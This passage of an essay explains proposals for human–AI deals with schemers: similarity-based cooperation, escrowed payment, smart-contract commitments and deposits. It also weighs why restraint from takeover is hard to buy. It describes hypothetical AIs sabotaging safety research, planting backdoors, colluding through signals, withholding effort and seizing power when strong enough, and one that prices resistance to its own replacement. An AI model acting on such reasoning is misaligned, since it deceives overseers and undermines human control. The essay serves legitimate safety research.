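In another approach, agents see only one number, which measures how differently they make the decision at hand. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, give an example in which each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the reported difference is at or below it. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection earns each 1. If only one player defects, the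 defector earns 4 and the other player earns 0.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate and earn 3 each. If one lowers its threshold to 0.75, the gap becomes 0.25. That player now cooperates half the time, and the other three quarters of the time. The player who lowered its threshold then earns 2.75 on average, which is less than the 3 it would earn by keeping its threshold at 1.

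Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that a suitable measure of difference can support every outcome that full transparency can. Learning to cooperate this way is harder. In their experiments, neural networks that started from random settings and repeatedly adapted to each other usually ended in defection. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves reached partial cooperation.

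The measure of similarity has to capture differences that affect the decision. Two AIs might share almost all their weights and differ only in whether they keep a certain promise. A human has no weights to compare with an AI's, but could submit a simple program to act for them, and the AI could submit a similar one. That would help only if the AI's program controlled the behavior the AI had promised.

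### Help that humans can check

Some deals do not require humans to predict how an AI will behave. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan, who studies dealmaking at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that it doesn't matter whether AIs have inner experiences as long as they respond to incentives. Pan separates what humans might buy from a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with theirs) according to when they can check that they have received it:

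| What humans buy | Example | When they can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of misalignment | The AI reveals how its copies secretly sabotaged safety research | Usually at once |
| Useful work | It does safety research without holding back | At once for some tasks, months or years later for others |
| Restraint | It does not try to take over | Mostly in retrospect |

Evidence is the easiest to buy, because a single copy of the AI can provide it in one conversation. If the AI points to a backdoor it has planted, humans can test the backdoor before they pay. Research is harder to judge, because humans may not know for years whether the AI withheld its best ideas. Pan notes that the AI might work honestly anyway if it thinks humans could catch it. But an AI that is good at AI research probably knows what humans can check.

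Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests postponing both the final check and most of the payment in deals with schemers, which are AIs that secretly pursue their own goals while appearing cooperative. A foundation would hold the money in escrow and invest it. Once humans had better tools for understanding AIs, they would examine the stored weights and records to decide whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. For this to work, the AI would have to care about a distant reward and trust humans to pay it.

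Redwood Research considers AIs with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Suppose such an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and could either try to seize everything or accept a promise of 2%. If it thinks humans are 60% likely to keep the promise, the promise is worth 1.2% of everything to it, so accepting is better than a 1% chance of taking it all. If its chance of success were 50%, humans would have to offer more than half, even if it trusted them completely. An AI that accepts while it is weak may therefore change its mind when it becomes stronger.

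### Promises in a separate program

An AI can also put a promise into a small program that it cannot change. DiGiovanni and Clifton study games in which players choose "commitment devices" to act for them, and the other side's decisions depend on the device, not on the player's intentions. They mention that smart contracts, programs like the DAO that hold money on a shared ledger, could help.

Suppose an AI transfers the reserve to such a program before humans deliver their side of the deal, and the program will pay them on a certain date. Humans then have to verify that the short program makes the payment, that it controls the reserve, and that the AI cannot change it or the ledger. If all of this holds, the payment doesn't depend on whether the AI later regrets the deal.

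A program can carry out a promise to hand over something it can already hold, such as money or a decryption key, if the conditions are ones it can check, such as a date or a digital signature. It can't enforce a promise of a tenth of everything the AI will ever own, because the AI could acquire resources that never pass through the program. It also can't check whether the AI is treating humans well, because nobody knows how to specify that exactly. A human panel could judge how the AI treats humans and control the release of the money, but the deal would then depend on the AI being unable to deceive or threaten the panel.

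For promises about conduct, the AI could leave a deposit that it loses if the panel catches it cheating. If cheating would gain the AI 10 units and the panel detects half of all violations, a deposit of 20 units is enough to remove the incentive. This assumes that the AI cannot take the deposit back.

### The promise not to seize power

An AI that seized power could take back its deposit, along with the ledger and any money in escrow, so no deposit is large enough to deter the attempt. It could also prevent the later investigation meant to determine whether it had cheated.

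Restraint is also hard to put into a separate program, because the AI has nothing to hand over. It is promising not to do something by any means, including means that humans haven't thought of. Pan observes that nearly all of the AI's copies would have to keep this promise in every high-stakes situation for a long time, whereas one copy is enough to provide evidence of misalignment. Pan therefore tentatively rates buying restraint as less valuable than buying useful work.

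Humans could hand over power in instalments and stop if the AI misbehaved. The supplement illustrates this arrangement's weakness with a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasts exactly ten rounds. Fear of retaliation can sustain cooperation for a while, but in the tenth round a player can defect without being punished. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. An AI would be in the same position once it had enough power not to need the next instalment.

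Humans could still make part of the promise checkable by paying the AI to reveal security flaws, backdoors and the signals its copies use to collude. They can confirm each disclosure and close off that route, which lowers the AI's chance of a successful takeover and so reduces how much they must offer it not to attempt one. But they cannot confirm that it has told them everything.

Pan also suggests shortening the period for which humans need the AI's cooperation. They could pay it for a month of honest work, then use examples of that work and of its earlier sabotage to train a replacement. The AI would probably charge more, since it would know it was helping to make itself obsolete.
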